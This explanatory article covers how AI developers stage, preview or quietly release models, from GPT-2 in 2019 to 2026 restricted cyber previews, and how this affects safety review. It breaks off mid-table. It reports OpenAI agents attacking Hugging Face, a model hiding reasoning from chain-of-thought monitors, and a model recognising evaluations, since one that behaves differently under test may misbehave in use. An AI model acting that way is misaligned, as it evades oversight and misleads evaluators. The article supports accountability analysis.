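# Staged, previewed and unannounced releases of AI models: effects on safety review and public accountability

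## How an AI model reaches the public

A company releases an AI model when it lets people outside the company use it. Some companies announce a model but let only chosen organisations use it. Others open it to everyone with the label "preview" or "experimental", or put it online under a code name without saying who made it. A company can also change a model that people already use without telling anyone, or keep a model for its own staff and never release it. The choice affects how long outside testers have to look for dangers before a model is widely used, and how much the public can later find out about it.

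Developers have mostly decided on their own how to release their models. Solaiman (2023) studied the models that companies and research groups publicised between 2018 and 2022 in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, and found no common standard for responsible release and no body in a position to write one. Later laws define release differently from one another.

### From training to retirement

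A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts the text in its training data well. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, so a test result strictly applies only to the checkpoint tested. Further training then makes the raw model follow instructions and refuse some requests.

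A model's first users are usually employees of the company that built it. This stage, called internal deployment, can begin well before anyone else sees the model, and some models are never released outside the company.

Testing may overlap with internal use. The developer runs its own evaluations and may also give outside testers (non-profits, specialist firms, government institutes) access for a limited period, called the testing window. The developer then decides whether to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of AI companies' published safety policies, quotes Amazon's account of this step. Amazon's staff evaluate a frontier model before deployment and report any result above a danger threshold to senior executives, including the head of the team that developed the model. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards as part of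 a "go/no-go decision". The assessment found no clear mention of people whose role is to advise and challenge management on such decisions.

Once a developer decides to release a model, it can do so in stages. In a staged release, each step gives more people access, or gives users more capability or more freedom of use, than the last. In a restricted preview, the developer announces the model but admits only organisations that it or a government has chosen, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In a public preview, anyone can use the model, but it is labelled as unfinished. At general availability, the developer treats the model as a finished product for ordinary customers. No rule requires a company to use every stage. At some point the developer normally publishes a system card, its own report on the model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards, though it may do so after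 the public has gained access. The developer later updates the model and eventually retires it.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

One of the two basic ways to use someone else's model is to access a hosted version, whose weights stay on the company's servers. The user types into a web page, or a program sends requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software call on another. Since every request passes through the company's servers, the developer can record and filter requests, limit how many a customer makes, close an account, replace the model or switch it off. Policy researchers call this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises its purpose as letting the developer enforce rules on use, monitor users and revoke their access.

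A developer can instead publish the model's weights as files. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy them, run them without an internet connection, train them further and remove content filters. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a set of recommendations from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, warns that a developer that has opened a model's weights cannot decommission the systems other people build with them, and that nobody may be able to monitor copies on private machines. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the breach and take legal action. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but taking down a download page does not affect copies already made.

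That control limits what outsiders can do with a model. Solaiman points out that people who use a hosted model through a web page can generally do little more than enter prompts and see the outputs. Researchers who have the weights can retrain the model, examine its internal workings and return a year later to exactly the same file, while those who depend on hosted access have to trust that the developer has not altered the model between experiments.

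### Four questions that "release" runs together

When a company says that it has released a model, a reader may take several things for granted that have no necessary connection.

A developer may release a model to a handful of partners or to anyone on the internet. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, the decision to make some part of a system available, from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources and usable tools to work with it. Free weights, for example, are of limited use to someone who cannot afford the computers to run them.

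How much the public knows about a model is separate from how many people can use it. A company can publicise a model that almost nobody may use, or let thousands of people use a model whose maker they cannot identify.

A developer may publish a model's system card, a safety document, on the day of launch, weeks later or never. The documentation lag is the time between first public access to the model and publication of the card.

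If the developer can change a model without renaming it, earlier test results may not apply to the current version.

The table gives the usual answers for the main release types. Individual companies depart from them.

| Release type | Who can use it | Is its existence public? | Safety documents | Does the version stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | Only if the developer discloses it | Often none in public | No |
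| Restricted preview | Organisations that the developer or a government has chosen | Yes | Varies; some developers publish a system card with the announcement | No general promise |
| Public preview | Anyone | Yes | May lag behind public access | No; the label warns of changes |
| Anonymous launch | Anyone who visits the site that hosts it | The code name is public, the developer's identity is not | None that users can connect to the model | No; it may also disappear |
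| General availability | Ordinary customers | Yes | Usually a system card or a shorter model card | Only if the developer offers a frozen version |
| Silent update | Existing users, who may not notice | The model is public, the change is not | Those for the earlier version | No |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the files and the hardware | Yes | Often a model card | Yes, for each copy |

The table has no separate row for staged release because it spans several rows. A developer might move a model from internal deployment to a restricted preview and then to general availability, and the answers would change at each step.

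### What safety review and accountability require

Safety review here means examining a model for dangers while there is still time to act on the findings. Reviewers need access before harm can occur, and enough time to use it. They also need sufficiently deep access, because some dangers appear only when a tester trains the model further or removes its safeguards, and a tester who can only type prompts will miss them. Solaiman adds that some effects may be undetectable before deployment and hard to trace to a particular system afterwards, so review has to continue once the model is released.

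Public accountability requires that outsiders be able to check which model is in use, who made it, what tests the developer ran and what those tests found. It also requires a person or organisation that must answer for those facts and face consequences if they turn out to be false or damaging. In 2023, Solaiman found that it was unclear who or what should be held accountable when an AI system harms someone.

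A release can serve one of these purposes but not the other. Ten weeks of confidential testing may uncover a serious flaw that the developer then fixes without the public ever learning of it. A detailed system card published a month after launch gives critics plenty to check but comes too late to inform the decision to launch.

### GPT-2 and the nine-month release of 2019

The best-documented early staged release is that of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, it could continue in coherent prose for a page, though OpenAI estimated that only about half its attempts were reasonable, even on familiar subjects.

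AI researchers at the time usually published their trained models, but OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but set no date for releasing the full model. OpenAI revised its position and adopted the term "staged release" only in May, as MIT Technology Review later recounted.

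| Month (2019) | Largest version released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on social impacts; a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report; a detector for GPT-2 text |

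(OpenAI's first posts give 117 and 345 million for the two smallest versions. The figures in the table come from its later documents.)

OpenAI could learn from the small model before deciding about the next one, but each step put weights on the internet permanently.

Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the larger versions: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, gives the main terms of the partnership agreement. A partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and hand over any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety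 grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. The arrangement allowed serious safety review, since the partners had months with a model that the public did not have. It provided weaker accountability, because OpenAI chose the partners and held a narrow veto over what they published.

The Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed news articles written by GPT-2. In their early work, a person picked out the better samples, and 72 per cent of one group judged the articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A later study removed this selection and compared model sizes. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model.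 That is a fair reading of the survey, but the survey measured how believable single articles were, not how much cheaper a disinformation campaign would become.

Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned four versions of GPT-2, training each one further on a small collection of white-supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist or anarchist writings. Each version produced propaganda in the vocabulary of its sources. The researchers then tested the output with Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Grover's accuracy fell steeply on the fine-tuned text, but it hardly ever mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few positive results from one account would be grounds for suspicion. A reviewer with only a plain chat window could not have run this experiment, which is why depth of access matters.

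OpenAI's own detection work was also discouraging. A simple detector identified text from the smallest model with 88 per cent accuracy and text from the largest with 74 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A stronger detector reached about 95 per cent on the full model. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need 99.9 per cent or better. When machine-written text is rare, even a detector with 95 per cent accuracy flags more human posts than machine ones. Suppose that one post in a hundred comes from a machine and that the detector is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both kinds of text. Of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts.

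OpenAI monitored public forums for misuse and found people discussing it, but few seemed able to do it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and in November the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse". Solaiman and colleagues admitted that this monitoring would probably miss a government or a skilled criminal group. The result also doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or whether there was little harm to prevent, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019.

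### The criticism, and the copies

Criticism was immediate. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative, with some suspecting a bid for publicity. VentureBeat reported that other scientists could not fully verify or reproduce the results.

The most detailed objections came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists, but no academics, try the full model before the announcement, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. It also objected that OpenAI had listed possible dangers without rigorously assessing them. EFF rejected the comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. Responsible disclosure ends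 in publication and depends on a manufacturer who can fix the flaw, but GPT-2 had no release date and no manufacturer could fix the public's readiness to believe fake text. EFF also doubted that any single organisation could objectively judge the effects of its own work.

OpenAI had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, accepted that fake media had existed since Photoshop but argued that it had never been so easy to make, and that researchers had to start weighing misuse before they published. EFF's position was closer to this than it looks, because EFF left open whether withholding the model was right and objected mainly to how OpenAI had done it. OpenAI later answered part of that objection through the partnerships and the published report.

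The copies were a harder problem. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had reproduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, and used about $50,000 worth of computing time donated by Google. Their model scored about as well as the original on most standard tests of text prediction. They put the weights online, partly to show that the delay was a weak barrier.

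From then until November, OpenAI was withholding a model even though anyone could download a near equivalent. Companies had also begun to release larger models. OpenAI kept to its timetable anyway, saying it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that obscurity offered no protection once OpenAI had described the method and published the smaller versions.

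Most of the replicators chose not to publish, but one team's decision to do so was enough to make a copy of GPT-2 public. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI could find out little about the progress of replication efforts, and the Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions but got no answer.

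Delaying a release helps only until somebody else can build the same model, and the developer does not control when that happens. GPT-2 was easy to copy because its method was published and a university group could afford to train it. A model that costs far more to train, using a method its developer keeps secret, should take longer to copy. The delay in 2019 was still useful. Middlebury's report came out in October, after the weights of Brown's copy had been released, and its findings on propaganda applied to the copy as much as to the original.

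### Solaiman's scale of release options

Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report, later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there set out the options on a scale. Solaiman lists six levels, from least to most open:

- fully closed: nobody outside the developer, or outside one group within it, can use any part of the system;
- gradual or staged: the developer opens the system in steps and uses the intervals to study risks and watch for misuse;
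- hosted: people use the model through an interface on the developer's servers;
- cloud or API: programs can query the model, and some developers also allow fine-tuning;
- downloadable: the weights are available, but other components, such as the training data, may not be;
- fully open: everything is available, including data and code.

Greater openness makes outside research easier and spreads power beyond a few rich companies, but it also makes misuse harder to control. According to Solaiman, large companies moved towards more closed releases after GPT-2, and the more open language models tended to have fewer than six billion parameters. Caution and commercial interest may each explain part of that shift.

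*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* still uses the scale as a starting point, but the scale is awkward in two ways for anyone interested in accountability. "Fully closed" covers both a model that its developer has described in public and one that outsiders have never heard of. Staged release is listed as a level although it is a movement between levels, and people use the term for different movements. In 2019, OpenAI released larger and larger models, each of them downloadable. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) instead described a single system that opens up from research papers to an API and finally to the weights. Partnership on AI likewise suggests that developers begin with restricted access and look for unexpected harms before they publish weights, and warns that the weights may leak in the meantime.

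In 2022, the British company Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

Solaiman found no standard length for a staged release, so the term can apply to a release spread over twelve days or nine months. A developer that announces a staged release without giving dates, as OpenAI did in February 2019, has therefore not committed to any particular amount of time for review. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a system's social effects generally takes at least several weeks, often months and sometimes years.

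## Restricted previews for selected partners

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, but developers in 2026 more often stage a release by audience. They finish one model, announce it publicly and give a small group of users access to a hosted version first. Between April and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave a leading model to chosen organisations before anyone else, and all three cited their model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

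### How a restricted preview works

The developer first announces the model, usually with test results and sometimes with a system card. It then invites the first users or picks them from applicants it has vetted. While they work with the model, the developer monitors their use, collects their reports and adjusts the safeguards. Finally, it decides whether to admit more people, who may get a more limited version than the first partners had.

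| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | That the model exists, and what its developer claims for it | Whether the claims are true |
| Choice of first users | Whom the developer trusts, if it names them | Who applied and failed, and why |
| Monitored use | Faults that appear in professional work; practical results, such as newly found software flaws | Determined attempts to defeat the safeguards; rare faults |
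| Adjustment of safeguards | Whether a fix works against a known weakness | Weaknesses that no partner had reason to look for |
| Wider access | How the model behaves with strangers, some of them hostile | What the preview contributed, unless the developer publishes it |

The first group to get access to a model can be very narrow. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the terms on which Google gives governments, healthcare providers and other defenders early access to its models. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners must track which employees use the cybersecurity model. They may open it only to their own security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams (penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Partners may simulate attacks and analyse malicious software for defence or academic research, but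 may not share or resell access.

These terms make misuse less likely, so the preview produces little evidence about it. An attacker might lie about the purpose of a request, break a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, or open a new account after losing the first, but a hospital's security team has no reason to try any of this.

Some partners receive a model without its safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google said it would give trusted defenders Gemini 4 Argon "without cyber guardrails" so that they could use its full defensive ability. These partners can find out how capable the unprotected model is, but not how easily an attacker would get around the guardrails. That evidence has to come from red teams, people the developer asks to attack the model.

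Partners are also too few, and too alike, to represent the general public. Suppose that a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in a million conversations. A preview with 100,000 conversations would have about a 90 per cent chance of producing no such answer. If 650 million people, the monthly audience Google claimed for its Gemini app in November 2025, each had one conversation, the model would give about 650 of them. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said in an interview for Albergotti's *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (2025) that Google tests heavily inside and outside the company, but that nothing can replace hundreds of millions of users trying something in many different ways. He is probably right, but a company gets that evidence only after the public has been exposed to the fault.

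### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing. It said at the time that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*). Anthropic wanted maintainers of important software to find its flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

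Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its broader skill at understanding and changing complex software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text developers use to measure usage). It also claimed that the model had already found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

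The public could not use Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic published a 244-page system card for it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had never before published a system card without selling the model, and it announced no plan for a commercial release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also published results from its tests of the model. These gave readers a second account, from an organization with no product to sell, although outsiders can test a hosted, restricted model only if its developer grants access.

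By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic said it was holding back from general release because that would need highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. The safeguards had to be precise as well as strong, because defenders and attackers use the same knowledge.

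On 9 June, Anthropic published a system card for two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Fable models were its route to a public release. They offer Mythos-level ability with safeguards that block or limit performance in risky areas, while the Mythos models stay with vetted organisations. It is unclear from the two announcements whether Anthropic was closer to finishing its safeguards than the post of 2 June implied, or whether it settled for less precise ones that restrict legitimate defenders along with attackers. The latter would explain why it still runs a separate verification scheme for security teams.

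The two-track arrangement has lasted, apart from a suspension the US government ordered in the summer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Only the safeguards therefore separate the public version from the one Anthropic considers too dangerous to sell freely. Security teams and life scientists apply for the less restricted version through separate verification programmes. The page's comparison table gives cybersecurity scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2, so readers cannot see there how much the safeguards reduce the model's cybersecurity ability.

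The same table shows how quickly a restricted model can lose its lead. Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched about three weeks later as an ordinary commercial model, scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards off. Anthropic had withheld a model in April, but by the autumn it was selling models of similar ability and restricting particular uses of them.

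### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, Reuters reported. This internal framework ranks models by what they can do and sets the controls that OpenAI must have in place before it develops or deploys them further. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

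On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, the first time it had placed a model at that level. According to the Indian news site Rediff, OpenAI explained that a suitably equipped Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test that uses known vulnerabilities. Because a model may have seen known vulnerabilities in its training data, OpenAI also ran an internal test designed to exclude that possibility, and Astra found two zero-days. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers.

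The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI planned to extend it "over the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and to developers. The company kept the most advanced cyber features for vetted users and offered wider defensive use through its Daybreak Blue programme. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

Astra's general release was restricted for days, whereas Mythos Preview never reached the public under its own name. A company can learn little from partners in a few days. OpenAI had delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build and test protections, so it took most of its precautions before any outside customer had access. The public knew in August about the delay and roughly why it was happening, but had to take OpenAI's word for how it used the time.

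The sharpest dispute about Astra was over its reported use of a technique called recurrent depth, an issue that early customers could not have settled. Most reasoning models work through a problem in readable text, known as a chain of thought, which safety staff can check for signs of bad behaviour. Recurrent depth moves some of that work into internal calculations that produce no text. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called it "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". He had helped investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, and said that the investigators had relied heavily on reading the agents' reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

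A customer who sends prompts to Astra sees its answers and perhaps a summary of its reasoning. The customer cannot measure how much of the reasoning happened out of sight. Greenblatt asked OpenAI to publish more about the design and to seek an independent assessment of its effect on monitoring. Admitting more partners would not have met either request. (OpenAI later shelved the planned public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.)

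### Gemini 4 Argon

Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September, four weeks before announcing a new flagship model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), published on 30 September, described the model as "rolling out soon". Trusted cyber defenders in Fairwind received it first. Paid developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were to follow, then everyone else. The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* noted that Google gave no date for general availability and that thousands of Google employees were already using the model.

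Google gave two reasons for going slowly. It was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release, and it wanted feedback from early testers while it refined its guardrails, according to a company statement quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. It named four areas of work:

- defences against misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which internal and external red teams tested;
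- resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a web page or document that it reads;
- monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, with the power to stop it;
- sealed environments for high-risk training and tests.

Cyber defenders can help with some of this. For example, a security firm that runs the model on real code may notice a successful prompt injection. Defenders are less able to judge whether the barriers against biological misuse work, and Google depended on its red teams for that.

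The wider release came 13 days later, on 13 October. The web page title of Kavukcuoglu's October post, also called *Gemini 4 Argon*, described the model as "now available for everyone". Only paying customers could use it, however, and people on the free version of Gemini still could not, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Google kept a separate version with specialised cyber abilities for Fairwind and said it would admit hundreds more partners to the programme, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

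Google repeated this with its next model, which it announced in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) on 28 October and opened to paying users on 10 November. Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) reported that only Fairwind's defenders had access between those dates, so that Google could gather feedback and strengthen its safety measures. That interval was also 13 days. The equal intervals could reflect a fixed timetable, since previews would probably vary in length if Google widened access only when its findings justified it, but two releases are too few to tell. Thirteen days is also shorter than the several weeks that Solaiman gave as a minimum for serious research on a system's social effects.

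Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has 217 pages, and a separate model card has 14. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read both, welcomed their length in *Gemini 4 Argon* but called the safety report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also accused Google of changing which earlier model it compared Argon with from one measure to the next, so that Argon always came out ahead. According to the model card, red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which is informative only to readers who know the thresholds.

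### The case for restricted previews, and its objections

Supporters of restricted previews argue first that they give software maintainers a head start on attackers. A flaw in widely used software is dangerous until its maintainers write a fix and users install it. If maintainers get a powerful flaw-finding model first, they can fix some flaws before attackers have it. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* makes the same case for Fairwind.

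Glasswing partners reported 10,000 serious flaws, which is good evidence that the tool can find them but weaker evidence that software became safer, because finding a flaw does not fix it. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws. A long list of unpatched flaws would also be dangerous if it leaked.

The value of the head start also depends on when others obtain a comparable model. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have one within 6 to 12 months of June 2026, and warned that they might release it without safeguards. Copies of GPT-2 similarly limited the value of delaying its release in 2019, though defenders now have something useful to do with the delay. A 13-day preview gives them much less time. Google can reply that Fairwind partners keep the version without guardrails after the public gets the guarded one, so their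 advantage lasts as long as the guardrails hold.

But early access for some organisations puts others at a disadvantage. Glasswing's launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had to wait. A safety programme can also bring in business. Google tells Fairwind applicants to contact their Google Cloud account team, and directs anyone who is not yet a Cloud customer to a page on becoming one.

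Anthropic softened the problem by providing credits and donations and by including open-source maintainers, who often look after critical software without a budget. Its prices have also fallen. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the original rate. But in June, when it had admitted about 200 organisations, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

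A preview also limits how many people a mistake can affect. If Mythos Preview had damaged the code it was supposed to repair, about 50 organisations, rather than millions of customers, would have discovered the problem, and Anthropic could have withdrawn the model within hours. This is the most reliable advantage because it does not depend on predictions about attackers.

However, the number of users is an imperfect measure of the potential harm, so limiting access to 50 organisations is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic chose its new partners in June because so much depends on their software, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An intruder who took over one partner's account would have a model without the usual safeguards inside such an organisation. This is presumably why Google requires strong log-in protection and records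 of employee access, which reduce the risk.

The developer also chooses who examines the model. Partners are customers who depend on the developer for continued access, and they joined to secure their own systems rather than to publicly critique someone else's. Outside testers may be more independent, but the public can judge that only if it knows who they are. After Google released Gemini 3, a writer on Mowshowitz's blog complained that Google had not named its external testers, and suggested that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on launch day, even if their full reports took longer. Naming testers would be an easy improvement, but the developer would still decide whom to invite. The British institute's tests of Mythos Preview are valuable partly because the testers work for a government, not Anthropic.

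Lastly, the public learns from the announcement that a capability exists. Without the announcement, people outside Anthropic might have learned months later, or from an attack, that a model could find large numbers of serious flaws. Governments and companies could start to prepare in April because of it. When a developer keeps such a model for its own staff and doesn't disclose it, governments and companies have no warning to act on.

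Most researchers cannot check companies' claims about restricted models. In July 2019 a sceptic could at least run a smaller version of GPT-2, but nobody outside the partner group could run any version of Mythos Preview. The figures that companies publish are also hard to interpret. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* examined Google's claims for an earlier restricted cyber model, which had found 55 confirmed issues in a test on JavaScript software, against 47 for the standard version. Google had not published how often the model raised false alarms or how often maintainers accepted its corrections, and no independent tester had tried it in production. Without the false-alarm rate, readers cannot tell whether the model found those 55 flaws among 60 reports or 6,000. Scores from different companies are hard to compare too. In a footnote to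 its scores for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic explains that each laboratory's result on CyScenarioBench comes from a different set of tasks.

Some claims can be checked later. Once a maintainer has repaired a flaw and published the details, any competent programmer can confirm that it was real and serious. Programmers cannot use those details to check claims about what the model failed to find or how well its safeguards resist attack.

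Announcing a restricted model also advertises it, as critics of OpenAI suspected in 2019, since calling a product too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. Google had released no new flagship since November 2025, investors were worried about a delayed model, and OpenAI and Anthropic had moved ahead. On 30 September, two weeks before most customers could buy Argon, Google published the model's prices and a table of benchmarks on which it beat both competitors.

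The claim can be true despite the commercial motive. Anthropic and OpenAI also postponed income from the customers they turned away, and OpenAI's Critical rating drew a lot of hostile attention to the company. It is reasonable to treat the announcements as credible on the broad point that these models are much better at hacking than earlier ones, and to reserve judgment on exact figures until outsiders have reproduced them.

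### Is staging redundant when other safeguards work?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, doubts that staged release adds much protection of its own when people use a model through the developer's servers. If the new model is only slightly more capable than models already on the market, a misuser gains little from it. If it is much more capable, a careful developer will already have measured its dangerous abilities with tests that bring them out fully, and will have left a margin for underestimation. The developer will also have made the model hard to trick and will monitor requests for misuse. If it does all of this well, a narrow first release would prevent no further misuse.

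He then granted that no company seemed to him to do all of it very well. Staging matters more where testing before release is poor and misuse prevention is weak. He also expected it to matter more once small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible, but he did not think models had reached that point when he wrote.

Events have since moved closer to his exception. OpenAI has rated a model Critical, and Anthropic said in June that it knew of no developer with sufficiently robust safeguards against cyber misuse. Testing before release can also miss problems, because a model that behaves differently under test may pass and still misbehave in use. Mowshowitz found in Google's documents that Argon is much more likely than its predecessors to recognise when it is being evaluated, though he thought it unclear how far this distorts the results. On the developers' own evidence, the conditions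 that would make staged release unnecessary do not hold.

A restricted preview does not necessarily fix the red-teaming and monitoring that Stein-Perlman thought companies did badly. When Google gives defenders a model without cyber guardrails, their work does not improve the guardrails. The preview protects the public because attackers have no access, but that protection ends when the developer opens the model to paying customers it does not know. The safety of that wider release depends on red-team results and the quality of monitoring. A preview helps with red-teaming and monitoring only if the developer spends the time on them and is prepared to extend the preview when the results are poor.

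His argument also leaves out the strongest reason for Project Glasswing. He asks how a developer can prevent misuse of its own model, but defenders also need a head start against other developers' models, including those whose developers take no precautions. Even a company with perfect tests and safeguards would have reason to give maintainers early access to its model if it expected a careless competitor to match it within a year.

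Stein-Perlman tentatively proposes withholding fine-tuning and powerful scaffolding from the first users of a frontier model. Fine-tuning can train safeguards away, and scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. A restriction on scaffolding would be hard to enforce, since customers who can send requests from their own programs can usually build it themselves. As an alternative, he would give fuller access only to trusted users, or to so few untrusted ones that the developer can monitor them closely, which he insists it must then do.

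The restricted preview programmes of 2026 depend heavily on monitoring. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means Anthropic does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic is preparing a system that will run automated monitoring on data held in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible members of the cyber programme who already have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Security firms have good reasons to keep their clients' weaknesses confidential, but if one of these accounts were misused, Anthropic would have no stored conversations to review.

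## Public previews and late safety documents

Users can reasonably take a label such as "experimental" on a public preview as a warning that the model may make mistakes, change or be withdrawn. The developer may also use the label to decide when its safety report is due. If it publishes the report only when the model reaches general availability, millions of people can use the model before then, and the developer can still consider the report on time.

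In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once for each family of models, and that the next would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google set no deadline. It decides when a preview ends, and the report could follow a day or several months later.

### Measuring the delay

The documentation lag is measured from the day the public can first use a model. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after that date, though before general availability. First public access is a better starting point for judging risk than general availability, because accidents and misuse can begin as soon as strangers can use the model, whatever the release is called.

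| Model | First public access | First safety document | Days between | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks later | Weeks | None reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Fuller report due after general availability |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned at launch | No end date | "Not a frontier model" |
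| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 | None needed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, May version | 6 May 2025 | By 9 May 2025 | At most 3 | Google updates the card as the model changes |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Between 17 July and 20 August 2025 | 8 to 42 | None in the card |

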